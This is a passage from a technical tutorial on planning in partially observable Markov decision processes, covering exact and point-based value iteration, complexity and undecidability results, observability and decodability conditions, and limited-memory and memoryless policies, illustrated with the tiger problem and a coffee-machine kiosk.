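The optimal plan is to listen twice, then open the door opposite the sounds if they agree and listen a third time if they don't. Calculating this plan's expected total gives a second way to check the answer. Both sounds are right with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they disagree with probability 0.255, so the expected total is −2 + 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 2.72. The third step makes a positive expected total possible, because two steps don't leave enough time to hear two sounds and then act on them.

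### Exact value iteration

Hauskrecht credits Sondik's 1971 thesis and a 1973 paper by Smallwood and Sondik with proving that if finitely many vectors describe the value function with n steps left, then finitely many describe it with n + 1 steps left, and the formula above computes them. Exact value iteration repeats this backward step.

The number of vectors can grow very fast. A new plan consists of a first action and one old plan for each observation, so |Γ| old vectors produce |A| × |Γ|^|O| new ones, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. In the tiger problem, the count grows from 3 with one step left to 27, 2,187, 14,348,907 and then about 6 × 10¹⁴ with five steps left.

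Most of these vectors are redundant, as in the two-step table, and the algorithm can discard those not needed at any belief. Keeping five of the 27 leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for the next step instead of 2,187. Some algorithms generate all the candidates and then prune them. Others, such as the Witness algorithm, construct the best vector at a single belief, which takes little computation, and then search for beliefs where the current set is not yet good enough. But finding all the useful vectors is intractable in general, and pruning can't always prevent the growth. With three actions, ten observations and five old vectors, there are 29 million candidates.

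For an infinite-horizon discounted problem, the algorithm stops once a pass changes no belief's value by more than ε. The resulting values are within γε / (1 − γ) of the optimum, which is 3ε for γ = 0.75. The exact solution may have no finite description, because the limit of piecewise linear functions need not be piecewise linear.

### Point-based and sampling solvers

Point-based value iteration chooses a finite sample of beliefs and keeps only the best vector at each one, so with 100 beliefs it stores at most 100 vectors. To compute the new vector at a belief, the algorithm finds the old vector that is best at the belief each action and observation lead to. It combines these into one vector per action using the formula above, then keeps the vector of the best action.

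The result depends on which beliefs are sampled. If the sample for the tiger problem contains only 0.5, the algorithm never finds a plan in which opening a door is worthwhile, and it computes a three-step value of −3. If the sample contains the five beliefs the agent can reach by listening up to twice (0.030, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970), it finds the exact value of 2.72. Every vector is the true value of some plan, so the method can underestimate the optimum but can't overestimate it.

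Heuristic search value iteration also maintains an upper bound. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) summarise the guarantees for both methods in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. The point-based method's error depends on how densely the sample covers the beliefs, while heuristic search can make the gap between its two bounds as small as desired. Both guarantees rely on discounting.

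An agent can also plan as it goes, by searching forwards from its current belief. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so a complete search branches six ways at each step and has about 60 million branches after ten steps. Sampling solvers explore only some of them. Sparse sampling draws a few random observations after each action. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many runs, each starting from a hidden state drawn from the belief, and averages the results, trying promising actions more often. It needs only a simulator of the environment and can stop whenever time runs out, but its samples may miss a rare, disastrous outcome.

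### Shortcuts that underrate uncertainty

Solving the fully observed problem and then acting as if the most likely state were the true one can do badly because it ignores uncertainty about the state. In the fully observed tiger problem, the best action is always to open the safe door, so an agent using this shortcut never listens. At a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, it opens the right-hand door, for an expected reward of −6.5. With two steps left, listening from the same belief is worth 3.72. At a belief of 0.5, the agent picks a door arbitrarily, for an expected reward of −45.

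The QMDP method averages the value of each action over the whole belief, but computes those values as if the agent would see the true state from the next step on. In the tiger problem, this agent does listen at beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85, because listening is the least bad action when it is unsure. But with two steps left and a belief of 0.970, it opens the right door. Opening it is worth 5.68 including the last step, whereas listening again is worth 6.62.

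QMDP fails more seriously when an agent must act to obtain information. In an MIT example, a robot at a T-junction faces a reward of +100 down one arm and −100 down the other, and a map elsewhere shows which is which. QMDP assumes the robot will learn this on its next step anyway, so it assigns no value to going to read the map.

Another approximation plans as if the most likely observation will always arrive, and replans when it doesn't. This turns planning into a search without chance events. In the tiger problem, with two steps left and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the method assumes that the next sound will also come from the left. It correctly chooses to listen, but overestimates the expected total reward from those two steps as 5.68 instead of 3.72.

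### What the hardness results mean

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard. Their proof starts from a game in which a player and an opponent each set some of the variables in a logical formula, and the player wins if the formula is true. They turn this game into a POMDP in which random events replace the opponent. One clause of the formula is chosen at random and hidden from the agent, which is penalized if that clause is false. The agent therefore has to satisfy every clause to be sure of avoiding the penalty. The best expected reward is 0 if the player in the original game can always win, and negative otherwise.

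So no algorithm can solve every finite-horizon POMDP in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews two further hardness results. Finding the optimal value to within a fixed constant is also PSPACE-hard when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so accepting a small error doesn't help in general. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some optimal policies have no polynomial-size description, so unlimited computing time before deployment doesn't help either. These are worst-case results, so they give no reason to expect that a particular POMDP is hard, and the heuristic solvers do work on some problems.

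Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy achieves at least a given value. This matters little in practice for discounted rewards, because an algorithm can still approximate the optimal value as closely as desired. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.75, no reward exceeds 100 in absolute value, so the rewards after the first n steps change the total by at most 400 × 0.75ⁿ, which is less than 0.01 when n = 37. Such approximations can't always settle whether the optimal value reaches a given threshold, because the two may be arbitrarily close.

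Without discounting, even approximating the optimal value can be impossible. Suppose we want to maximize the probability of ever reaching a target state, and we know that the maximum is either above 2/3 or below 1/3. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no algorithm can correctly decide between the two for every POMDP. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute correct lower and upper bounds on this maximum probability, but the bounds may never meet.

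*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the difficulty with infinite horizons. An agent that observes nothing can wait or commit. Each wait has some chance, say one half, of moving it from a bad state to a good one. Committing in the good state reaches the target, while committing in the bad state makes the target unreachable. After ten waits, committing succeeds with probability 1023/1024, and each further wait raises that probability. The agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, but no policy attains it. An algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some policy reaches a target with probability exactly 1, but whether policies can come arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable.

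Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of avoiding a set of states forever in any POMDP. An engineer can therefore estimate how safe the safest policy is. But no general method can approximate the highest probability with which a policy could enter those states, because that is a reachability value.

### Fully observed planning is a linear program

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. We can write the planning problem for a finite discounted MDP in this form: minimise the sum of V(s) over all states, subject to

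V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Any V that satisfies all the inequalities is at least the optimal value in every state, so the smallest such V is the optimal value function. The coffee machine with a working light gives two unknowns and four inequalities, and the smallest solution is V(clean) = 40 and V(scaled) = 30.

The ellipsoid method made linear programming solvable in weakly polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in such a method can grow with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the operation count depends only on how many unknowns and inequalities there are. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026.

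An algorithm can therefore solve any finite discounted MDP in a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the rewards, probabilities and discount factor. Value iteration has no such guarantee, because it needs more and more passes as the discount factor approaches 1. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which both players see the state.

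Neither result makes POMDPs easier to solve. A linear program for a POMDP would need an unknown for every belief or every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of this program would still take exponential time.

### Informative observations

Some POMDPs have structure that rules out the hard cases. Golowich and colleagues require the observations to say something about the state at every step. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and let Ob and Ob′ be the distributions of the next observation if the state has distribution b or b′. The POMDP is κ-observable if

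‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ κ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and κ is a positive constant. A scaled coffee machine rattles 80% of the time and a clean one 20%, so the pump's noise satisfies this with κ = 0.6.

Under this condition, an agent that starts with the wrong belief soon corrects it. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected error after t steps is at most (1 − κ⁴)ᵗ S, where S is the number of states. The distant past therefore hardly matters, and a policy that uses only recent steps is close to optimal. They find a policy within ε of the best in time

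H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) / κ⁴),

where H is the number of steps, O and A are the numbers of observations and actions, and C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial when κ is fixed, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Such times can still be enormous. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, while n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰. For the kiosk, the error bound falls below 0.01 only after 39 rounds, and there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of actions and noises that long. The theorem shows that informative observations remove the worst of the difficulty, but it doesn't supply a practical algorithm.

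The condition excludes every problem with fewer observations than states. It also excludes the standard tiger problem, because the sound after opening a door gives no information about where the tiger is. The condition can fail even when every two states produce different distributions of observations. Suppose a machine has two parts, each working or broken, and a test checks one part at random each round and reports which part it checked and the result. Any two of the four states give different distributions of reports. But an agent that believes the parts are either both working or both broken, with equal probability, expects the same distribution of reports as one that believes exactly one part is broken and it is equally likely to be either. These two beliefs are far apart but predict the same reports, so κ is 0.

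### Decodability

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses a weaker condition that covers the machine with two parts. A decoder guesses the current state from the latest observation alone, possibly at random. The POMDP is ρ-decodable if, at each step, some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. When the test reports that the first part works, the decoder can toss a coin to guess the condition of the second. This decoder is right half the time in each of the four states, so ρ = 0.5.

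If ρ is fixed, the algorithm of Dobson and colleagues finds a policy within ε of the best in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time is a polynomial in the size of the input, multiplied by

(C₁AOSH / ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ),

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

The proof adds the decoder's guesses to the observations. If the agent knew that a guess was correct, it could discard everything earlier and apply the Bayes filter from that state to what has happened since. The agent doesn't know which guesses are correct, but over about log(1/δ) / ρ steps at least one is, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ρ = 0.5, ten guesses in a row are all wrong less than once in a thousand times. The agent therefore keeps its recent history and a probability distribution over when the last correct guess occurred. Rounding this distribution to a grid leaves a finite number of cases, which dynamic programming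 can solve. Unlike the argument of Golowich and colleagues, this proof doesn't require errors in the belief to shrink over time. The belief may depend on the whole history, as long as it can be approximated from the recent history and the rounded distribution.

Decodability is also easier to check than observability. A linear program finds the best decoder and its ρ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best κ is NP-hard. Every κ-observable POMDP is decodable with ρ at least a constant times κ². A POMDP in which each observation can come from at most m states is also decodable, with ρ = 1/m, because the decoder can pick one of those states at random.

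A decoder that ignores the observation and guesses uniformly achieves ρ = 1/S, so the condition is weak unless ρ stays well above that as the problem grows. It can't when there are few possible observations, because ρ is at most the number of observations divided by the number of states. For a robot in a building with 1,000 locations that each look like one of ten types, ρ is at most 0.01, and the 1/ρ in the exponent makes the time bound useless. The model of Dobson and colleagues also requires the observation to determine the reward.

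Golowich and colleagues argued that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for observable POMDPs, and Dobson and colleagues extended the argument to decodable ones. Both arguments assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of ETH in October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. The two arguments therefore no longer establish their lower bounds.

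Slightly weaker versions of these bounds may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to base many such bounds on an older conjecture instead, one that the refutations leave open. That conjecture implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^(1−δ)), for any δ > 0. The form of the bound for observable POMDPs suggests a construction that turns a 3SAT formula with n variables into a POMDP of size about 2^(√n). If the construction has that size, the older conjecture still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

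The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) makes no difference to real planning problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The PSPACE-hardness and undecidability results do not depend on ETH.

### States that reveal themselves, and states the agent can't lose

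Observability and decodability make approximate planning faster over a fixed horizon, while other conditions make some infinite-horizon questions decidable. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defines a POMDP as weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent can work out the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. An example is a system that keeps resetting at random and signals each reset.

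Belly and colleagues replace the belief with the set of states that are still possible. There are only finitely many such sets, so the result is a finite MDP. In general this gives wrong answers, because it discards the probabilities. In the tiger problem, for example, the beliefs 0.5 and 0.970 correspond to the same set. But if the observations keep revealing the state, the lost information can't accumulate, and the finite MDP is enough to decide whether some policy meets certain requirements on infinite runs with probability 1.

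The tiger problem fails this condition because listening never gives certainty. The kiosk fails it too, because the condition has to hold for every policy. An attendant who descales knows that the machine is clean, but one who only brews never learns its state for sure.

Revelations don't make exact planning fast. A weakly revealing POMDP with n + 2 states may need 2ⁿ − 1 steps before a revelation is possible. Bovy and colleagues consider a stricter condition, in which every state has some chance of producing an observation unique to it, and prove that finite-horizon planning is still PSPACE-hard. They take the POMDP built from a logical formula and reveal the true state to the agent half the time. The agent may still see no revelations, so a perfect score still requires a perfect solution to the original problem. If every observation is either the exact state or a blank, the problem is only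 NP-complete, because a policy needs to track just the last revealed state, when it appeared and the current time.

Fijalkow and colleagues study posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state, it therefore always knows it, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. For these POMDPs, their algorithm approximates the highest probability of reaching a target to any desired accuracy. It builds a tree of beliefs and maintains lower and upper bounds on that probability. The bounds converge because an agent that stays long enough in one part of the problem either learns the hidden details that matter there, with as much confidence as desired, or can reach only finitely many beliefs.

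The class includes the tiger problem if opening a door ends the game, since the tiger stays put while the agent listens. It also includes MDPs drawn from a known list with known probabilities. It excludes problems in which the hidden state changes at random and the observation doesn't show how. For example, if the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening, the agent can't be sure from the next sound where it went. Similarly, a rattle at the kiosk doesn't show for certain whether the last brew left scale in a clean machine.

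## Acting on limited memory instead of the full belief

When the model is unknown, or a good policy over beliefs is too hard to compute, an agent can keep a simpler memory in place of its belief. A game-playing agent may store the last few frames of video. A small controller may switch between a few internal modes as observations arrive. A recurrent neural network updates a list of numbers after each observation, using a rule it learned in training.

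Sinha and Mahajan call any such memory an agent state. The agent computes its new state z′ from the old state z, its latest action and the latest observation:

z′ = φ(z, a, o).

The belief also fits this description, but updating it requires a model of the environment. An agent can update a window of observations without a model, so it can use a window even in an environment it knows nothing about.

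### Testing the agent state

If the agent state is an information state, the agent can act optimally using it in place of the full history. We can show that it isn't one by finding two histories that lead to the same agent state but, for some action, give different expected rewards or different probabilities for the next agent state.

Suppose the attendant at the kiosk with the broken light remembers only the latest action and noise. The histories "brew, rattle" and "brew, rattle, brew, rattle" then produce the same agent state. If the machine was clean at the start, the chance of scale is 57% after the first history and 89% after the second, so the expected reward of brewing again is 6.6 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. This pair of histories is enough to show that the agent state fails the test. Showing that an agent state passes requires an argument that covers every history, like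 the one for counting brews when the pump is silent.

To pass the test, an agent state must be enough to predict both its own next value and the expected reward. A state that never changes predicts its next value perfectly, but it usually doesn't determine the expected reward.

If the agent state is not an information state, the Bellman equation over agent states may no longer give the best policy. A policy that changes over time may also beat every stationary one, and a stationary policy may do better by randomising.

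### What a stationary policy can miss

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves both facts with one problem, which has two hidden states, two actions and no informative observations. In one state, action A earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while B loses R and leaves it there. In the other state, the roles of A and B are reversed. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the expected total discounted rewards are as follows.

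| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always take the same action | −9 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 9 |
| See the state and take the right action | 10 |

An agent that always plays A ends up in the state where A loses and stays there. An agent that chooses by coin toss is right half the time. An agent that alternates may be wrong on its first step but is right afterward, because playing A always leads to the state where B earns, and playing B to the state where A earns. The total rewards are all proportional to R, so increasing R can make the gaps between the policies arbitrarily large.

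Singh and colleagues recommended searching among randomised stationary policies. They set time-varying ones aside because these need a clock and are expensive to search.

Sinha and Mahajan illustrate the value of time-varying policies with an example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024). The hidden state is the agent's position, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent starts at position 1 and observes only whether its position is odd or even. The correct action is 0 at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, …, where the gaps grow by one each time, and 1 everywhere else. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward one position. A wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to position 1.

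Nothing here is random, so the agent can follow a fixed list of actions (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and never make a mistake. Its discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. It needs to know the time but nothing else about its past.

If the agent can't use the time and acts only on the latest observation, it has four deterministic policies:

- Two of them choose 1 at odd positions. The agent then makes a mistake at position 1 forever, for a total of −10.
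- Choosing 0 at odd positions and 1 at even ones gives the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, …, for a total of 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53.
- Always choosing 0 gives 1, 1, −1 over and over, for a total of (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), or about 4.02.

Randomising hardly helps in this problem. Sinha and colleagues searched the randomised stationary policies in steps of 0.01 and found a negligible improvement.

Letting the policy use a short clock helps much more. A policy with period L cycles through the same L decision rules. Sinha and colleagues found the best deterministic policy for each period up to ten.

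| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period isn't always better. With period 3, the agent can combine its clock with the odd or even observation to tell six steps apart. It takes five correct actions and one wrong one, which sends it back to position 1 just as the clock starts again. A clock with period 4 already shows whether the time is odd or even, so the observation adds nothing until the agent makes a mistake. Doubling or tripling a period never hurts, because the longer cycle can repeat the shorter one.

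Sinha and Mahajan's example of useful randomisation has three hidden states and no observations. Action 0 earns −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and action 1 always earns −0.5. The agent starts in the state where action 0 earns −1. A deterministic stationary policy has to repeat one action forever. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy picks action 1 with probability about 0.39 at every step.

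A clock can even take the place of memory. Sinha and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which a sign at the start shows whether the goal is up or down at the far end. The agent must walk along a corridor of identical cells to the junction. Without a clock, an agent that acts on a window of recent observations needs a window longer than the corridor. With a clock that repeats every three steps, it needs only its latest observation. It sets off at once if the goal is up and waits one step if the goal is down. In the corridor, it moves during two of every three steps. It reaches the junction at a different point in the clock's cycle depending on where the goal is, so it can use the clock to decide which way to turn.

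### One agent, many decision makers

An agent with limited memory may forget by step 6 what it knew at step 5. Its decisions at different steps are therefore like those of teammates who have the same objective but can't share everything they know. Sinha and Mahajan classify the problem as decentralised control even though there is only one agent, because decentralised control is the theory of several controllers with different information.

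Limited memory makes planning difficult because a good decision at one step depends on the rules used at the others. Suppose the problem of Singh and colleagues lasts two steps, with R = 1 and no discounting, and starts in the state where A earns. The plan "B, then B" totals −2. Changing only the first action to A raises the total to 2, and changing only the second raises it to 0. Changing both gives "A, then A", which also totals 0. Each change is the best response to the original plan, but making both is worse than making only the first. This can't happen in an MDP, because the agent sees which state it has reached and the best action there doesn't depend on how it got there.

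### The designer's approach

We can restore dynamic programming by taking the viewpoint of a designer who writes all the decision rules before the run begins. (How a forgetful agent should reason when it acts is a separate question.) The designer's "action" at each step is a whole rule π, which gives the probability π(a | z) of each action a for every possible agent state z.

The designer sees nothing during the run but can calculate ξ(s, z), the joint probability that the hidden state is s and the agent state is z. Under rule π, the expected reward is

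r(ξ, π) = Σ ξ(s, z) π(a | z) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all s, z and a. The next distribution ξ′ also follows from ξ and π, because the designer knows the transition and observation probabilities and the update rule φ. This gives the Bellman equation

V(ξ) = max over π of [ r(ξ, π) + γ V(ξ′) ].

There is no average over observations here because ξ′ is certain. The solution is a fixed sequence of rules, one for each time step.

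In Singh and colleagues' problem, the agent state never changes, so ξ reduces to the probability q that the agent is in the state where A earns the reward. A rule is the probability p of playing A. With R = 1, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the next value of q is 1 − p. For γ = 0.9, the solution is V(q) = 9 + |2q − 1|. Starting from q = 1/2, the designer chooses either A or B first and then alternates, for a total discounted reward of 9.

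The same formulas show why a stationary policy should toss a fair coin. If p never changes, then q = 1 − p from the second step onwards and the expected reward is −(2p − 1)². This reaches its maximum of 0 when p = 1/2.

Sinha and Mahajan prove that randomising is unnecessary when a policy's rule may change with time. Their proof uses the convexity of V, but the earlier argument about making all the random draws before the run also works. Each combination of time and agent state occurs at most once in a run, so drawing its action early makes no difference. The argument fails for a stationary policy because the agent would have to reuse a single draw every time it returned to the same agent state.

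The designer's approach takes a lot of computation. With 3 actions and 10 agent states, the designer has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic rules to consider at every step, and with 20 hidden states, ξ consists of 200 probabilities. The designer also needs to know the model.

The search can also include the update rule φ. A finite controller chooses both an action and its next internal mode, so finding the best controller with a given number of modes amounts to finding the best memoryless policy in a larger POMDP. This problem is still intractable, but Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) show in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that restricting the controller or the POMDP can make it much easier.

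### When the agent state is nearly an information state

An agent state that fails the test by a small margin should cost the agent only a little. To make this precise, suppose we write down a reward r(z, a) and transition probabilities P(z′ | z, a) for the agent state, and solve the resulting MDP. For every history and action, the reward must be within ε of the true expected reward. The probability of any set of next agent states must be within δ of its true probability. Sinha and Mahajan call this an approximate information state. The resulting policy falls short of the best history-dependent policy by at most

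2 [ε + γ δ (max V − min V)] / (1 − γ),

where V is the value function of the MDP we solved.

At the kiosk with the silent pump, the number of brews since the last descaling is an information state. After n brews, the expected reward from another brew is 4 + 6 × 0.75ⁿ. Suppose the attendant can't count past 6, so one agent state covers "6 or more". The current count and the action still determine the next count exactly, so δ is zero. In the "6 or more" state, the expected reward lies between 4 and 5.07, so using the midpoint gives an error of at most 0.53. With γ = 0.8, the attendant loses at most 2 × 0.53 / 0.2 = 5.3.

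The actual loss is zero, because the attendant with the short counter can follow the same policy that is best with an unlimited counter. Starting from a clean machine, that policy is to descale after every six brews, for a total of about 36.1. The general form of the bound discounts errors according to when they can first occur, which reduces the bound from 5.3 to 1.4. A large bound therefore doesn't show that the memory is inadequate, although a small one guarantees that the loss is small.

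The bound also suggests training a recurrent network's memory with a penalty that grows with ε and δ, so that the network learns to predict its own rewards and next state. Sinha and Mahajan report that the penalty considerably improved performance on the larger tasks in a standard set of grid worlds.

### Learning with an imperfect agent state

Q-learning estimates from experience how valuable each action is in each state. In an MDP, it converges to the correct values under any exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every state. If the agent treats an imperfect agent state as the real state, Q-learning can still converge, but the result depends on the exploration policy. This is because the same agent state can correspond to several hidden states, and the exploration policy affects how often the agent is in each of them.

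Sinha and colleagues tested this on a problem with six hidden states, two possible observations and γ = 0.9. The best stationary deterministic policy based on the latest observation is worth 2.63, and the best policy with period 2 is worth 6.79. They ran Q-learning with three exploration policies for each kind. The stationary policies it learned were worth 0, 1.06 and 2.63, and the periodic ones 6.79, 1.06 and 0.53. In each case, only one exploration policy led to the best policy. They say that what makes a good exploration policy for this purpose is still an open question.

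### How long a window needs to be

A window of recent actions and observations works well if older ones hardly affect the belief. Researchers call this property filter stability, meaning that if two agents start with different beliefs but see the same observations, their beliefs converge.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, construct a policy for a known model with finitely many actions and observations. The agent uses only a window of recent actions and observations. It assumes a fixed belief at the start of the window and applies the Bayes filter to everything since. There are only finitely many windows of a given length, so this produces finitely many beliefs and an MDP that we can solve. The loss depends on how far the resulting belief is from the true one at the end of the window.

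The speed of forgetting depends on the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the distributions that follow from two different states overlap. For each pair of states, we take the smaller of the two probabilities of every outcome and add these up. The coefficient is the lowest total for any pair. Let D_T be this coefficient for the transitions, under the worst action, and D_O the one for the observations. Then the expected distance between the two beliefs after n steps, adding up the absolute differences, is at most 2αⁿ, where

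α = (1 − D_T)(2 − D_O).

The fixed belief must give positive probability to every state that is really possible.

Suppose a scaled coffee machine rattles 60% of the time and a clean one 40%. Brewing scales a clean machine with probability 0.25, and a scaled machine stays scaled, so D_T = 0.25. The two noise distributions overlap by 0.4 + 0.4, so D_O = 0.8. This gives α = 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. The bound on the distance is 0.70 after 10 rounds and 0.01 after 50. But there are about 10³⁰ possible windows of 50 rounds, so a guarantee of this kind can require a window too long to compute with.

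With the original pump, which rattles 80% or 20% of the time, α is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, so the formula guarantees nothing. More informative noises make the bound worse because a single surprising observation can push two beliefs further apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the theorem of Golowich and colleagues on informative observations covers this pump and shows that old errors fade. In the tiger problem, listening leaves the tiger where it is, so D_T is 0 and the formula again gives no guarantee. In this case the limitation is real, because no fixed number of recent sounds determines the belief.

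### Finite memory for long-run averages

The bounds above are for discounted rewards. For the long-run average, *Finite-memory strategies in POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves that a finite controller can come as close to the optimal value as desired in any finite POMDP. An agent that gets no informative observations can do so with a sequence of actions that eventually repeats.

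In general, no window is long enough. Suppose an agent learns once, at the start, whether left or right is the winning side. It then has to bet at random moments, can only wait in between, and never learns the results. While the waits are short, its window contains an earlier bet that it can copy. Eventually a wait is longer than the window, and from then on the agent behaves the same way whichever side wins. If both sides were equally likely at the start, it wins half of its later bets on average. A controller that stores the winning side permanently needs only two modes and wins every bet.

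The theorem doesn't bound the number of modes needed. A controller turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, so we can calculate its long-run average and try controllers one after another. If we could compute a sufficient number of modes from the POMDP, we could stop the search there and approximate the optimal value. No algorithm can approximate the optimal value for every POMDP, so there is no computable bound on the number of modes needed.

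Chatterjee and colleagues define the long-run average as the limit inferior of the running average. If the limit superior is used instead, some POMDPs have no finite controller that comes close to the optimum.

### How good are memoryless policies?

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, the simplest useful agent state. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, and the problem of Singh and colleagues shows that even the best may perform very poorly. Changing a policy can raise the value of one observation but lower that of another, so we have to fix a distribution over starting states before we can rank these policies.

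Benchmark results are more encouraging. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) trained memoryless policies with Sarsa(λ), a learning algorithm that credits each reward to a series of earlier actions as well as the last one. They tested it on four problems from earlier papers.

In one grid world, the agent sees only the eight squares around it. The learned policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for the best policy when the agent knows its exact position. In an office with 89 states, the learned policy reached the goal in 77% of trials. The best earlier method, which used memory, succeeded in 59%, but its successful trials typically took fewer steps.

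In one small maze, three squares look the same to the agent, and one of them is next to a penalty square. To avoid the penalty, the best memoryless policy moves north in all three, so in one corner the agent keeps bumping into a wall until it slips sideways by chance. This policy earns 0.024 per step. When Loch and Singh also let the agent use its previous observation, it earned 0.112 per step, about as much as policies that other researchers had computed over beliefs.

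van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite a larger comparison from 2023. In it, policies that Cohen and Parmentier computed by integer programming came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of the problems. These results don't contradict the worst-case theorems. Loch and Singh suggest that many well-designed engineering problems may have good memoryless policies, since engineers choose which sensors to install. Benchmark averages say little about a new problem in which important information appears early and is needed much later.

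van Zuijlen and Antunes also propose a fast way to find deterministic memoryless policies whose rule may change with time. In an MDP, an algorithm can improve the rules for all time steps at once. Here that can backfire, as in the two-step example, so their algorithm changes one step at a time. To evaluate a change at step t, it needs two things: the probability of each hidden state at t, which depends on the earlier rules, and the value of each action in each hidden state, which depends on the later rules. The algorithm sweeps forwards and then backwards through the steps, so that after each change it has to update only one of these quantities for one neighbouring step.

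The total never falls, and the algorithm stops when no change at a single step would raise it. The policy it stops at may not be the best one. In the two-step example, "B, then A" has a total of 0, and no single change raises it, but "A, then B" has a total of 2.

In tests on randomly generated POMDPs with 200 hidden states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, the method took 0.7 seconds, while a method that gradually adjusts action probabilities took 516 seconds to reach the same value. On a problem small enough to check all 16.8 million policies, both methods found the best one. For the larger problems, nobody knows how close the resulting policies are to the best memoryless policy.

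Learning such a policy from experience can fail even in a tiny problem. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) wanted policies that people can read, in the form of decision trees. Their agent has to ask questions about its position, such as "is x at most 1?", before it moves, and it forgets the answers after each move. A deterministic policy that acts only on the answers so far is a decision tree, and it is also a memoryless policy in a POMDP because the exact position is hidden.

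The test was a four-square grid where one question per move is enough to act optimally. Q-learning found the optimal tree in only 3% of runs, but when the agent could see its position, it found the optimal policy about half the time. The usual failure was a tree with no questions, which makes the same move everywhere. Giving the algorithm access to the hidden position during training helped somewhat. The kind of credit assignment that had worked for Loch and Singh didn't solve the problem here, so it isn't a general solution.

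To test whether hidden information was the cause, Kohler and colleagues repeated the experiment on a classification task in which the next position doesn't depend on the current one or on the action. This version is equivalent to an ordinary MDP, and the algorithms reliably found the best tree. The result supports their explanation, though the problems were very small. They recommend training an unrestricted policy first and then fitting a tree to imitate it, although the closest imitation doesn't always get the highest reward.

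## Agents that forget, and environments that respond to the policy

A designer can fix all the decision rules before a run begins without considering what the agent will believe partway through. But the agent carrying out those rules can use its current belief about where it is to check whether the planned action is still the best one. In an ordinary POMDP, it is still the best one if the plan was ex ante optimal, meaning that it had the highest expected value before the agent observed anything.

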